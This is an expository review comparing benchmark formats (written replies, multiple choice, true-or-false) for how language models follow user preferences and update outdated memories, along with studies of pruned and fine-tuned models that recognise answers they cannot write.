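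Every request comes in three formats. The model writes a reply, chooses among four options, or judges a single option in a true-or-false question, such as whether a traditional inn in Kyoto "would be the one for me". Histories in the main tests range from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens, but Guo and colleagues compared the formats only at 37,000 tokens, using the hardest form of expression. They tested the effect of length only on written replies. GPT-5's and GPT-5 mini's scores fell significantly with each increase in length up to 142,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's showed no consistent decline.

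Guo and colleagues conclude that true-or-false questions reflect preference following better than multiple choice. Their main evidence is a blind test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered without the conversation history. It scored 56.3% on multiple choice, where chance is 25%, and 54.6% on true-or-false, where chance is 50%. After correcting for guessing, these scores are about 42% and 9%.

The question for the woman who avoids gyms shows the cause. She asks how to stay active, and the options are community dance events, gym classes, a structured home workout and a weightlifting schedule. Three are routine workouts, so the dancing stands out. This seems avoidable at least sometimes, although Guo and colleagues call it unavoidable when a preference is a dislike. HorizonBench's wrong replies express different values of an attribute, and only one is the outdated option. A gym question could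 likewise include just one routine workout and rule out the other two wrong options for different reasons, such as a bad knee or a fear of water.

True-or-false questions aren't clearly more sensitive, though. When Gemini saw only the conversation that revealed the preference, it scored between 95% and 97% in both formats, about 40 points higher than with no evidence. The advantage of true-or-false questions is that the blind score is close to chance, so a tester can interpret the result without measuring a separate floor. But they still test recognition, because the model can see from the option in the question what to search for.

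### Why written replies separate the models

RealPref also claims that written replies better distinguish models that follow preferences unprompted from those that don't. The seven models ranked similarly in all three formats, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini led the rest by much more when writing replies. Guo and colleagues recommend generation as the main task partly for this reason.

Some of that extra separation would appear even if every format measured the same ability. By the floor correction used for HorizonBench, if two models have the same floor *f* and the shares of preferences they track differ by Δ*p*, their scores differ by

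Δ*a* = (1 − *f*)Δ*p*

On a sample of RealPref's true-or-false questions, GPT-5 mini scored 81.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 67.9%, a difference of 13.6 points. With a floor of 50%, that implies a difference of about 27 points in tracking. With Gemini's multiple-choice floor of 56.3%, the same difference in tracking would change the score by only about 12 points. Written replies have a much lower floor when an ordinary answer usually violates the preference, so their scores should reflect nearly the whole difference. However, RealPref's grader scores written replies from 1 to 5, which makes them harder to compare directly with percentages.

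The need for models to use the history on their own initiative probably widens the gap further. Guo and colleagues also tested the models with a reminder. With it, five of the seven did better on preferences they had to infer than they had done without it on preferences users had revealed. Those five could evidently use more of the history than their unprompted replies suggested. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved, but not enough to do the same, perhaps because they were already using more of what they knew.

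Writing style also affects the scores. Claude Sonnet 4 graded each reply for awareness of the preference, alignment with it and general quality. A reply must mention the preference to score above the minimum for awareness, and it must give tailored suggestions and explanations to get the top score for alignment. A reply that recommends a good traditional inn in Kyoto without mentioning the preference may have used it perfectly and still score worse than one that begins "Since you prefer traditional places to stay".

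Longer replies have more room for such explanations. With 142,000-token histories and no reminder, GPT-5 mini's replies averaged 935 tokens and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's averaged 638. The reminder lengthened DeepSeek's to 931 and left GPT-5 mini's almost unchanged. The two models therefore differed in reply length as well as in what they remembered, though this doesn't prove that length raised the scores. In *LikeBench* (2025), a test of how much simulated users like a chatbot's replies, GPT-5's long answers made the best use of knowledge about the user but fitted the desired length less well than Claude Sonnet 4's. A rubric that rewards only the use of such knowledge favours longer answers.

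The influence of the grader's own preferences is harder to rule out. RealPref tested no Claude models, so its grader can't have favoured its own family. The grader's scores also correlated well with those of human graders (0.88) and of DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.86). But two graders can rank replies similarly and still differ on how far apart the models are. This happened in *ProactBench* (2026), which tests what chatbots offer beyond the literal request. On one of its measures, GPT-5.5 came first with all three graders, but its lead over the next model was 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as grader, 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6.

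The wider separation in RealPref therefore isn't evidence that written replies measure tracking more accurately. Written replies are the better test for someone choosing an assistant, who presumably wants initiative as well as memory. Testing only what a model has remembered would require adding the reminder and, ideally, grading only what the reply recommends.

### Neither benchmark replaces a recorded preference

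The 1,000 preferences in PrefEval's main test never change. RealPref leaves changing preferences to future work, although its hardest form comes close to testing them. The woman who ends up dancing was at first willing to try the gym, so a model that relied only on the first session might recommend a gym. But she is forming a preference in this example, and the benchmark records no earlier one that it replaces. A model that remembered every preference but never updated any could get full marks on PrefEval's main test and nearly full marks on RealPref.

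Zhao and colleagues ran a side test with conflicting preferences. In conversations of 100 turns, the user first stated one preference and later the opposite, and the model had to follow the later one. Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B did better in this test than when the user had stated only the later preference. Mistral 8x7B did slightly better with an unrelated extra preference than with a conflicting one.

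The paper suggests that conflicts can strengthen a model's ability to track evolving preferences. Its other explanation, that a second statement on the same topic draws attention to that topic, seems more likely. If a user asks for detailed summaries and later for short ones, both requests draw the model's attention to length. A model that then writes short summaries may have updated its belief about what the user wants, or it may just be following the latest statement. A stronger test would count how many of the wrong replies followed the earlier preference, and would include changes that the user only implied.

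### PersonaMem and preferences that do change

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) presents the first version of PersonaMem, a benchmark in which users' preferences change over time. It follows 20 invented users over as many as 60 sessions, and models choose among four replies. The wrong replies use outdated or irrelevant information. Across 15 models, accuracy averaged 72% when the correct reply recalled why a preference had changed, but only 43% when it acknowledged the latest preference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 9% on the latter, below the 25% expected by chance, so it must have chosen some of the wrong replies more often than random guessing would.

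A model may therefore recall the history of a preference but fail to apply its current value, even when it is given the options. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a reply that mentions the reason, such as a gluten allergy, is easier to match to the conversation.

PersonaMem also has a "generative setting", in which a program scores the four prepared replies by the probability the model assigns to them, so the model doesn't write anything. A similar method barely agreed with written answers in Chandak and colleagues' experiments.

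*PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested written replies alongside multiple choice. The benchmark has 5,000 questions. Its users mostly reveal their preferences while doing something else, such as asking for help with an email, and some of those preferences change. GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6% with four options and 46.2% in writing, so the large gap found in PrefEval is absent. Correcting the multiple-choice score for guessing lowers it to about 27%, which would put the written score well ahead.

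The test's design may explain this surprising result. The filters removed questions that a model could answer without the history, and only about 30% of questions passed them all. This probably made the options less revealing than RealPref's. The standard for written replies may also have been easier to meet, because a reply with many suggestions can satisfy a preference by accident. Having models write replies without the history would show how often this happens.

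The scores may also be too high. Three copies of GPT-5-Chat graded every reply, including GPT-5-Chat's own, and combining their votes doesn't remove a bias that all three share. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found such a bias in GPT-5 even when it graded medical answers against fixed criteria.

Accuracy across all the models averaged 35.4% on changed preferences and 40.1% on unchanged ones. The difference is in the same direction as in HorizonBench, but it is weak evidence of trouble with updating because the figure for changed preferences varied by about 10 points either way. These results also aren't broken down by format, so they don't show whether models update less reliably when they have to write. Models had far more trouble telling the user's preferences from other people's, scoring 17.5% on those questions.

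Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on different mixtures of questions. Trained on 80% multiple choice and 20% written replies, it scored 53.8% on multiple choice and 56.0% on written replies, ahead of GPT-5-Chat on both. A version trained only on multiple choice did 13.1% worse on written replies, and one trained only on written replies did 18.2% worse on multiple choice. Training in one format evidently transfers only partly to the other. But GPT-5-Chat graded the written replies both during training and in the final test, so the version trained only on multiple choice could not learn which replies that grader scores highly. This may explain some of its lower score on written replies, even if it tracked preferences just as well.

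## STALE and Memora: noticing that a memory is outdated and acting on it

STALE and Memora, both from 2026, use written replies to test how models handle information that has changed. PrefEval and RealPref also collect written replies, but their preferences rarely change, while HorizonBench includes changing preferences but only has the model pick a reply. Models often have the newer information but still answer from the older, although a written reply doesn't always show which one a model used.

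### A cyclist with her leg in a cast

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) study what they call implicit conflict, in which a user's later remark makes an earlier statement untrue without explicitly contradicting it. In their example, a user says she loves her daily ten-mile bike ride to the office. She later complains that her doctor wants her leg cast on for at least six more weeks, but never says she has stopped cycling.

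Three questions, called probes, then test what the model makes of this.

| Probe | Question in this scenario | A reply passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| State resolution (recognising the change) | Does the user still commute by bike? | shows awareness that the old information may no longer hold |
| Premise resistance (resisting the old state) | Since she enjoys her bike commute, which scenic route could she take tomorrow? | challenges the premise or acknowledges the new state |
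| Implicit policy adaptation (applying the new state) | I have a meeting at the office tomorrow. How should I get there? | recommends something that fits the new state and isn't vague |

The model answers each question in free text, in a separate call so that it can't pick up hints from the other questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sees the old and new statements, the reason they conflict and all three replies, and marks each reply as a pass or a fail. In a check of 240 replies, people agreed with about 96% of its decisions.

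STALE's probes test whether a model recognises a change, but they aren't multiple-choice, since none shows answer options. The first comes close because it is a yes-or-no question that contains the outdated value, and the word "still" hints that something may have changed. All 400 of STALE's scenarios involve a change, so a model that always answered "probably not" would pass this probe every time. The second probe also names the old state. Only the third requires the model to find both the old state and the new one itself.

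### Where the conflicts come from

In half of the scenarios (Type I), both statements concern the same attribute. For example, a user says she lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for an apartment in Portland. In the other half (Type II), a change in one attribute undermines another, as when a user who cycles later mentions having a cast.

Language models wrote the statements, starting from a list of 104 everyday attributes such as commuting, debts and pets. Human reviewers then rejected pairs in which the new statement was too weak to invalidate the old one, or did so too openly. Each pair is split across two short conversations in a history of 50, which totals about 152,000 tokens. The other 48 come from an older benchmark, and Chao and colleagues removed any that might be relevant to the changed fact. They also checked the dates, because a broken leg heals with time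 and a question asked a year later would have a different answer.

Some of the inferences still look weak. In one Type II example, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The intended conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. A reply can pass the first probe despite this doubt, since it need only show that the old information may be out of date. On the third probe, the grader could well fail a reply that only asks whether the user is still in Portland.

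### Passing one probe and failing another

Chao and colleagues tested nine language models and six memory systems, which store notes on past conversations and search them when asked a question. All six memory systems ran on GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the percentage of replies that passed for a selection of these models and systems. The row for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the project's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*.

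| | Recognise: Type I | Recognise: Type II | Resist: Type I | Resist: Type II | Apply: Type I | Apply: Type II | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
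| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| LiCoMemory | 15.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| CUPMem | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

The full history is too long for GPT-4o-mini, so the model received a shortened version that kept both relevant conversations. Missing messages therefore don't explain its scores.

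These are separate pass rates, and they don't give the number of scenarios in which a model passed one probe and failed another. They do limit it. If a share *s* of scenarios passes the first probe and a share *t* passes another, the share that passes the first and fails the other lies between

max(0, *s* − *t*) and min(*s*, 1 − *t*)

On Type I scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the change but accepted the outdated premise in 62% to 70% of cases, and recognised the change but failed to apply it in 21% to 29%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the ranges are 72% to 76% and 37% to 61%. LiCoMemory sometimes showed the opposite pattern, as it must have passed the third probe on at least 7% of Type I scenarios in which it failed the first.

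Failing the second probe is weak evidence of an outdated belief, at least for a model that passed the first. When a user in a cast asks for a scenic cycling route, recommending one is a bad answer, but the model may do so more because it was asked to than because it missed the injury. A tester who used only leading questions would wrongly conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro had missed most of the changes.

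### Evidence that the system retrieved and didn't use

LightMem was the best of the five existing memory systems, so Chao and colleagues looked at what it retrieved before answering. On the first two probes, its 20 retrieved notes included the new evidence 77.5% of the time. LightMem still failed 56.1% of those cases on the first probe and 99.0% on the second. On the third probe, it retrieved the new evidence 67.8% of the time and failed 78.6% of those cases.

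One user lived in Seattle and later settled in Austin. Asked whether the user still lived in Seattle, LightMem correctly answered that the user had moved to Austin. When the second probe requested neighbourhood resources in Seattle, the old Seattle note ranked first, the best Austin note ranked tenth, and LightMem gave Seattle advice. LightMem also failed the third probe, but this time none of the 20 retrieved notes mentioned Austin. Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't distinguish this search failure from the failure on the second probe.

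CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, tries to settle such conflicts before any question arrives. After each new conversation, a language model decides which stored facts to keep, replace or mark as stale, including facts in related areas of the user's life. The system can no longer base an answer on a stale fact. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's average score from 8.7% to 68.0%. About four-fifths of the gain came from the first two probes.

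CUPMem's scores on the third probe are much lower, at 32% and 43%. One possible reason is that CUPMem sometimes marks an old fact as unsafe without having a replacement. This would tend to produce cautious, general advice, and the grader fails vague replies. STALE also lacks a control needed to interpret CUPMem's high scores on the first two probes. It has no scenarios in which the facts stay the same, so a system isn't penalized for treating facts that are still true as outdated.

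### Counting joint successes

Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, reran STALE's 200 Type II scenarios in a different setting and did record joint results. In their version, an agent leaves a team, the other members change the shared state, and the agent returns with its old memories. Their system, also called TRACE, decides which of those memories the agent may still use. The reported percentages for TRACE with Qwen3.5-122B convert into these counts:

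| | Applied the new state | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both of the first two probes | 78 | 23 |
| Failed at least one of them | 27 | 72 |

The two kinds of success clearly tend to go together, since the top left cell would hold only about 53 episodes if they were independent. But in 50 episodes, a quarter of the total, the agent managed one without the other. A tester who used only direct questions, or only practical requests, would have misjudged those episodes.

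The weakness on leading questions almost disappeared in this rerun. Only seven of the 200 episodes had a pass on exactly one of the first two probes. TRACE doesn't fully explain this, because the simpler memory methods didn't show the weakness either in a smaller run of 60 episodes. A baseline called Static passed 28% of the recognition questions and 27% of the leading ones, while another method, MemTX, passed 22% and 35%. Chao and colleagues call the weakness pervasive, which is true in their setting, but it seems to depend heavily on how the history and the question are given to the model.

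### Memora's penalty for obsolete memories

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues introduced Memora in *From Recall to Forgetting* (ACL Findings, 2026). Memora covers weeks to months of a user's life, during which information is added, revised or deleted. Deletions are hard to test with multiple choice because they may leave no new value to offer as the correct option. For example, if a user gives up her gym membership, the model should just stop planning around the gym.

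Memora's score, FAMA, rewards replies for using what is still valid and penalises them for relying on what is obsolete. Xiong and colleagues, who also ran their agents on Memora, report both parts. Call *V* the rate at which replies had the valid information and *R* the rate at which they kept the obsolete information out. For TRACE and MemTX with three language models each, the reported FAMA averages all fall within half a point of

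*F* = *V* − ½(1 − *R*)

With Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, TRACE had *V* = 54.4% and *R* = 76.4%, which gives 42.6%, and the reported score was 42.8%.

Suppose the woman who moved from Leeds to York asks for a restaurant, and the assistant suggests one in York and another "near your flat in Leeds". The reply includes the current city, so *V* = 1, but it also treats the old one as current, so *R* = 0. The formula gives it 0.5. A reply with only York gets 1, and a reply with neither city gets 0. A reply with only Leeds gets −0.5, or 0 if the score can't go below zero.

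This formula was fitted to averages, so the rule for a single reply could differ. Multiplying *V* by *R* also comes within two points of all six averages, but it would give the York-and-Leeds reply zero. Neither score is obviously right. Half a mark seems generous for a reply that sends someone to a city she has left, but the reply also gives her a usable suggestion.

The penalty for obsolete information works only alongside the reward for valid information, because an assistant that remembers nothing is never out of date. Xiong and colleagues tested a method that starts the returning agent with an empty memory. With Qwen3.5-122B, it kept out 99.9% of the obsolete information and had the best overall accuracy of the six methods on Memora, 72.4%, but it had only 38.9% of the valid information, compared with 55.6% for MemTX.

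### Vague replies, hedged replies and lucky ones

An open-ended test can reveal an outdated belief without listing the outdated value as an option, provided the tester has a record of both the old and current values. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) does this with 468 changing facts about public figures and organisations, such as which team a cyclist rides for. A language model reads five retrieved statements and writes an answer, and software searches that answer for the current value and each earlier one. The search can therefore distinguish an answer that names a former team from one that names a team the cyclist never rode for.

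STALE's marking is coarser. On the third probe, "cycle in as usual" and "allow plenty of time and check the traffic" both fail, the first because it uses the outdated state and the second because it is vague. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 29% failure rate on Type I may therefore include vague replies as well as outdated ones, so its rate of outdated replies could be much lower. Sorting the same replies by whether they use the new value, the old value, both or neither would give that rate without running the tested model again.

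"Both" is the hardest of these to mark. Murshed calls an answer or a retrieved context hedged if it names the current value and an earlier one. By that definition, "she moved from Leeds to York" is hedged even though it is correct, just like "somewhere in Leeds or York", which leaves the matter open. A string search can't distinguish the two, and it is also unreliable when one name contains another, as happens in three of StaleBench's 468 facts. Some memory systems routinely produce text that names both values. When LangMem used the model GLM-4.6 to manage its notes, it merged facts into short chronologies, and 72% of the notes it ranked first named both values.

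A model grader can interpret a written answer, but it needs a rule for hedged ones. In one STALE example, a user kept two nights a week for friends, then started night shifts that left one evening free. The second probe assumed the user still had two nights free and asked to schedule two meetings. LightMem's reply acknowledged the night shifts but didn't fully resist the request, and the grader failed it. Read literally, the grader's instructions would pass any reply that acknowledges the new state.

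A model may also give an outdated or hedged answer because it can't tell which stored statement is newer. Murshed compared two memory methods that always ranked the same statement first, but one deleted older versions of each fact and the other kept them. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly when the older versions were deleted and 32.7% when they were kept. When each statement included its year, it scored 98.3% with both methods. Without the years, keeping the older versions left the model with two contradictory statements and no reliable way to tell which was later, so those errors are weak evidence about its ability to update. A conversation normally preserves the order of events, but a memory system that stores undated notes loses it.

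The opposite problem is that a reply can pass without reflecting the user's situation. "Take a taxi" suits a woman in a cast, but it also suits anyone with an important meeting. The empty-memory method roughly indicates how often this happens. On STALE's Type II scenarios, it passed the third probe 12.5% of the time with Qwen3.5-122B, 20.5% with Gemini 3 Flash and 23.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It passed both of the first two probes in at most 3% of episodes, so it evidently had no record of the changes and its advice must have fitted them by chance.

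That gives written replies a floor, much like the one guessing gives multiple-choice tests. With 12.5% as the floor, the correction used for HorizonBench lowers the score of TRACE with Qwen on the third probe from 52.5% to about 46%. In Chao and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 passed the third probe on 17% of Type II scenarios, which is within the range that agents with no memory reached, but the set-ups differ too much to conclude that GPT-5.4 was only lucky.

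### Whether these are the failures that multiple choice finds

The failures in HorizonBench and STALE look similar. In HorizonBench, cutting the history down to the relevant conversations didn't help, but adding a sentence that stated the change did. In STALE, LightMem usually retrieved the new evidence but answered from the old. Both results suggest that many errors arise after retrieval, when the model has to work out what a remark about a cast or a promotion implies.

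STALE has no condition in which the user states the change outright, so it can't show how many failures come from missing an implied change. Xiong and colleagues tested TRACE, which includes a step that looks for facts a later event has implicitly undermined. In all three models, its average score on STALE's Type II scenarios was 18.5 to 27.5 points higher than that of the best comparison method. On Memora, where the replacements are explicit, it scored one to two points below MemTX on FAMA. The contrast fits the idea that implicit changes are the hard part, though the two benchmarks also differ in many other ways.

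The rates can't be compared because HorizonBench's 29% is the share of wrong choices that were outdated, while STALE's failure rates cover all replies, including vague ones. Memora's penalty depends on how much obsolete information the replies contain. The tests also involve different kinds of change. A leg in a cast rules out cycling to work, but becoming a chief executive doesn't rule out a taste for Socratic discussion. HorizonBench is scored from a recorded option, while a Gemini model judges each STALE reply, including those from other Gemini models.

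A fair comparison would need a paired design using STALE's histories and third question. The model would first write advice for getting to the office. In a fresh call, the same model would choose among four suggestions, including a cycling route and a taxi. A grader would sort the written advice into the same four categories plus "vague".

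## Compressed and fine-tuned models that recognise answers they fail to write

When a model picks York from a list but writes Leeds, it may have the right information and fail to produce it, or it may have got the answer from the list. To investigate, researchers in 2026 started with questions that models answered correctly in both formats, compressed the models or trained them further, and checked which format the models got worse at. Other researchers left the model unchanged and gave it a hint after it failed. None of these experiments involved beliefs, but they give the most detailed picture of how a model can choose an answer that it doesn't write.

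### Asking again after pruning

Large models are expensive to run, so developers often compress them. Pruning compresses a model by removing some of its weights. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with WANDA, a method that scores each weight by its size and the strength of the signals reaching it, then drops the lowest-scoring ones.

Wen and colleagues tested the model on TyDi QA, a multilingual question set, using 200 questions in each of nine languages. The prompt included a source passage, so the task was closer to reading than to recalling facts from training. The model wrote its answers using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. For multiple choice, they took the most probable of four options as the model's answer.

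The same pruning affected languages unequally, lowering written accuracy by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Wen and colleagues also found that, of the questions the original model had answered correctly in both formats, 50% became recognition-only after pruning in Bengali, 39% in Swahili, 35% in Arabic, 34% in Russian and 12% in English.

Guessing can't explain these items, because the pruned model failed few questions in both formats. If pruning had erased the answers and the model had guessed among four options, it would have failed about three questions in both formats for every one it still got right only in multiple choice.

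The English figure is harder to interpret. Written accuracy in English barely fell, so the pruned model probably gained nearly as many correct answers as it lost. Some of the 12% may therefore come from the flips between right and wrong answers that any small change to the model would cause. The figure covers only questions that the original model got right, so it leaves out flips from wrong to right.

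The pattern also appeared in Mistral-7B (38.7% of questions) and Phi-3-mini (49.6%), compared with 28.1% for Qwen3-8B across languages. But in the smaller Qwen3 models, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as written accuracy. Size alone doesn't explain this difference, because Phi-3-mini is also small.

### The Azores and the third-placed token

Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427". The pruned model wrote "the 15th century" but still picked the correct multiple-choice option. The first token of the correct answer had fallen to third place in the pruned model's ranking, so greedy decoding, which takes only the top-ranked token, missed the answer.

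When the pruned model recognised the correct answer but failed to write it, the answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 among about 152,000 possible tokens. For questions that the original model had already failed, the median was 17. Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning usually lowers an answer's rank rather than erasing it.

The Azores example is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The year 1427 is in the 15th century, so the pruned model's answer is vague rather than false. It was marked wrong because the scoring rule requires the model's answer to contain the reference answer. The third-ranked token was also presumably "Around", which is little evidence of whether the model could still find the year. The rank of "1427" once the model had written "Around" would be more informative.

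Beam search and sampling, two other ways of generating text, give better evidence. Beam search develops several likely answers at once and compares them. Sampling chooses each token at random, favouring likelier ones. Wen and colleagues tried both on 100 questions per language and counted a question as recovered if any of the resulting answers was correct.

| Pruned Qwen3-8B | Greedy answer correct | Any of five beams correct | Any of ten samples correct |
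|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 28% | 49% | 60% |
| Swahili | 39% | 55% | 74% |
| Arabic | 36% | 49% | 57% |

Across all nine languages, pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with a correct answer among ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. So pruning mostly changed which answer greedy decoding produced. A user would still need some way to tell which of the ten samples was correct.

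Drawing ten samples per question recovered 30.2% of the pruned model's 560 greedy failures. This may understate the recovery rate for failures caused by pruning, since the original model also failed about 480 questions, probably many of the same ones. Recovery was 59% in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali, the language with the most recognition-only items. For many Bengali questions, the options may therefore have done more than reveal an answer the model could almost produce without them.

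A single worked example in the prompt also cut the difference in written accuracy between the original and pruned models, from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili, from 14.0 to 3.5 in Russian and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The example may have made the answer easier to find, or it may only have shown how short and exact an answer should be. The second explanation would be enough for the case of "the 15th century".

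### Whether the options were too easy

Multiple-choice and written accuracy start from different levels, so Wen and colleagues also measured each drop relative to the accuracy available to lose. If *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the accuracies before and after pruning and *c* is what guessing would score, the normalised drop is

*d* = (*a*₀ − *a*₁)/(*a*₀ − *c*)

Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%. With *c* = 25%, this is a drop of 0.05, which matches the reported average. The average drop for written answers was 0.21. When the model saw the options but had to write its answer, the drop was 0.10. Seeing the options therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between the written and multiple-choice drops, and the rest comes from scoring the options by probability instead of having the model write.

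In another check, Wen and colleagues replaced the distractors with answers spelled as much like the correct one as possible. The share of recognition-only items hardly changed, at 26.5% compared with 27.2%. They also tried lists that left out the correct answer. Written accuracy was 46.9% with no list, 42.2% with three distractors and 32.1% with four unrelated candidates, but 75.8% when the list included the answer. So a list evidently doesn't help just by showing what an answer should look like.

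Even with these controls, a model could pick the correct option by matching words, without working out which phrase answered the question. The correct answer in TyDi QA is normally a phrase from the passage, whereas the distractors were answers to other questions, so the correct option was probably often the only one of the four that appeared in the text. Using distractors with similar spelling wouldn't prevent this, but using other dates from the same passage would, much as HOPTOM took its distractors from the story. The results may therefore partly show that pruning damages reading more than it damages word matching.

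### Fine-tuning and the habit of explaining

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can produce a similar gap. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions whose answers gave the correct option and an explanation. They tested it on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, without giving it any source text. On matched items, exact-match accuracy for written answers fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy on the same facts barely changed.

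Chen and colleagues examined 300 answers that were right before fine-tuning and wrong after it. In 77.3% of them, the problem was the format or length rather than a loss of facts. For example, the fine-tuned model might begin with the right answer and then keep explaining, which exact-match scoring counts as wrong. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90.0% of the 300 answers.

The token ranking also supports this. The correct first token ranked first almost as often after fine-tuning as before, so the problems mostly began after that token, unlike in the pruned model. A model grader would probably have accepted many of these replies, which would have narrowed the format gap without any change to the fine-tuned model.

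Multiple-choice scores sometimes fell too. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 64.75 to 49.03.

Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts, then continued training them on unrelated ones. The models' ability to write the original facts collapsed, while their accuracy on yes-or-no questions declined more gradually and settled at a higher level. The models had also learned to verify the facts before they could write them. Because Davidson and colleagues used a model grader for both formats, strict string matching can't explain this gap. Training can therefore weaken written recall more than recognition, even if Chen and colleagues' headline figures exaggerate the effect.

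Chen and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss by training the model to keep its next-token probabilities on general text close to those of the original model. This raised its full TriviaQA score from 43.95% to 51.62%. Ordinary training on the same text lowered the score to 32.87%, so the gain didn't come simply from training on more general text.

### Giving a model the first token

If answers often fail because they start with the wrong token, supplying the right first token should fix them. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this on 16 open models. They asked factual questions without any source text, placed the first token of the correct answer at the start of the reply, and let the model continue. They excluded one-token answers because the cue would have been the whole answer.

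The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, it corrected 46.3% of errors and made 5.5% of the previously correct answers wrong. It fixed about two-thirds of the errors in which the correct token had ranked second to fifth, but under a third of those in which it had ranked below the top thousand, which fits the idea of demotion.

But the cue also gives information away. Someone who knows nothing about the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris after hearing that the host city starts with "P". Sok and colleagues ran several controls for this:

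- A random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average.
- A plausible but wrong first token lowered the accuracy of two Llama models by 7 to 15 points.
- A general opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by less than a point.
- The cue's advantage over the best of the model's own likely starts wasn't largest when only one answer in the dataset began with that token. It was generally larger when between two and 20 answers did.

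The first three show that the cue has to be right, which we would also expect if it worked by giving away information. The fourth is better evidence, but it counts only answers in the dataset, and a question usually rules out most of those.

Sok and colleagues addressed the problem more directly with a crossed-cue test. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two about cities, and tested each question once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's. They compared cases in which the model had rated the two starts about equally likely. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about as often with the wrong start (78%) as with the right one (74%), so a changed answer alone meant little. However, across four models, confidence in the continuation was higher after the right start on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

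So the models had some information about the answer beyond what the cue supplied, though the effect is modest and this information rarely let them find the answer unaided. When Llama-3.1-8B tried 36 possible first characters, it produced at least one correct answer for two-thirds of questions, but it usually preferred the wrong opening it had chosen without help.

Step-by-step reasoning provides evidence that doesn't depend on a cue. Llama-3.1-8B solved 77% of the errors it could correct with a cue in at least one of 16 reasoning attempts, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70B version, the figures were 62% and 47%. The two methods largely recover the same answers, which makes it less likely that the cue was just giving the answers away.

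### Words that models recognise but can't name

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, asked six models to name the word that each of 2,406 dictionary definitions described, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese. A model failed on a definition if none of its 21 attempts gave an acceptable word. Depending on the model, this happened for 15% to 29% of the English definitions and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones.

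After a failure, the model had to pick the word from four options, presented in four different orders. The item counted as a recognition-positive failure if the model picked the word in at least three orders, and as a recognition-negative failure if it did so in at most one. Xia and colleagues then gave the model the word's first letter, or its first character in Chinese, and asked again.

| All six models together | English | Chinese |
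|---|---|---|
| Recognition-positive failures | 1,779 | 2,689 |
| Recognition-negative failures | 159 | 551 |
| Ratio | 11.2 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| Ratio with harder distractors | 5.7 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Named in 20 more attempts without a hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Named with the correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Named with a wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

In one case, Qwen2.5-72B had to name the belief that countries should manage their international relations without seeking input from others. It answered "isolationism" 21 times. But it picked the correct answer, "unilateralism", in all four orderings of the options, and wrote it in 20 out of 20 attempts when told that the word began with "u".

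The ratios are much less certain than the effect of the hint. Using harder distractors, whose definitions overlapped with the one given, roughly halved the English ratio. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a decoy that partly fitted the definition, the four models they tested consistently chose the decoy 28% to 41% of the time. Models can evidently pass by choosing the option that fits best, even if they could not have named it. Putting the right word back raised the rate by 48 to 61 points, so choosing the best fit doesn't explain all of their success.

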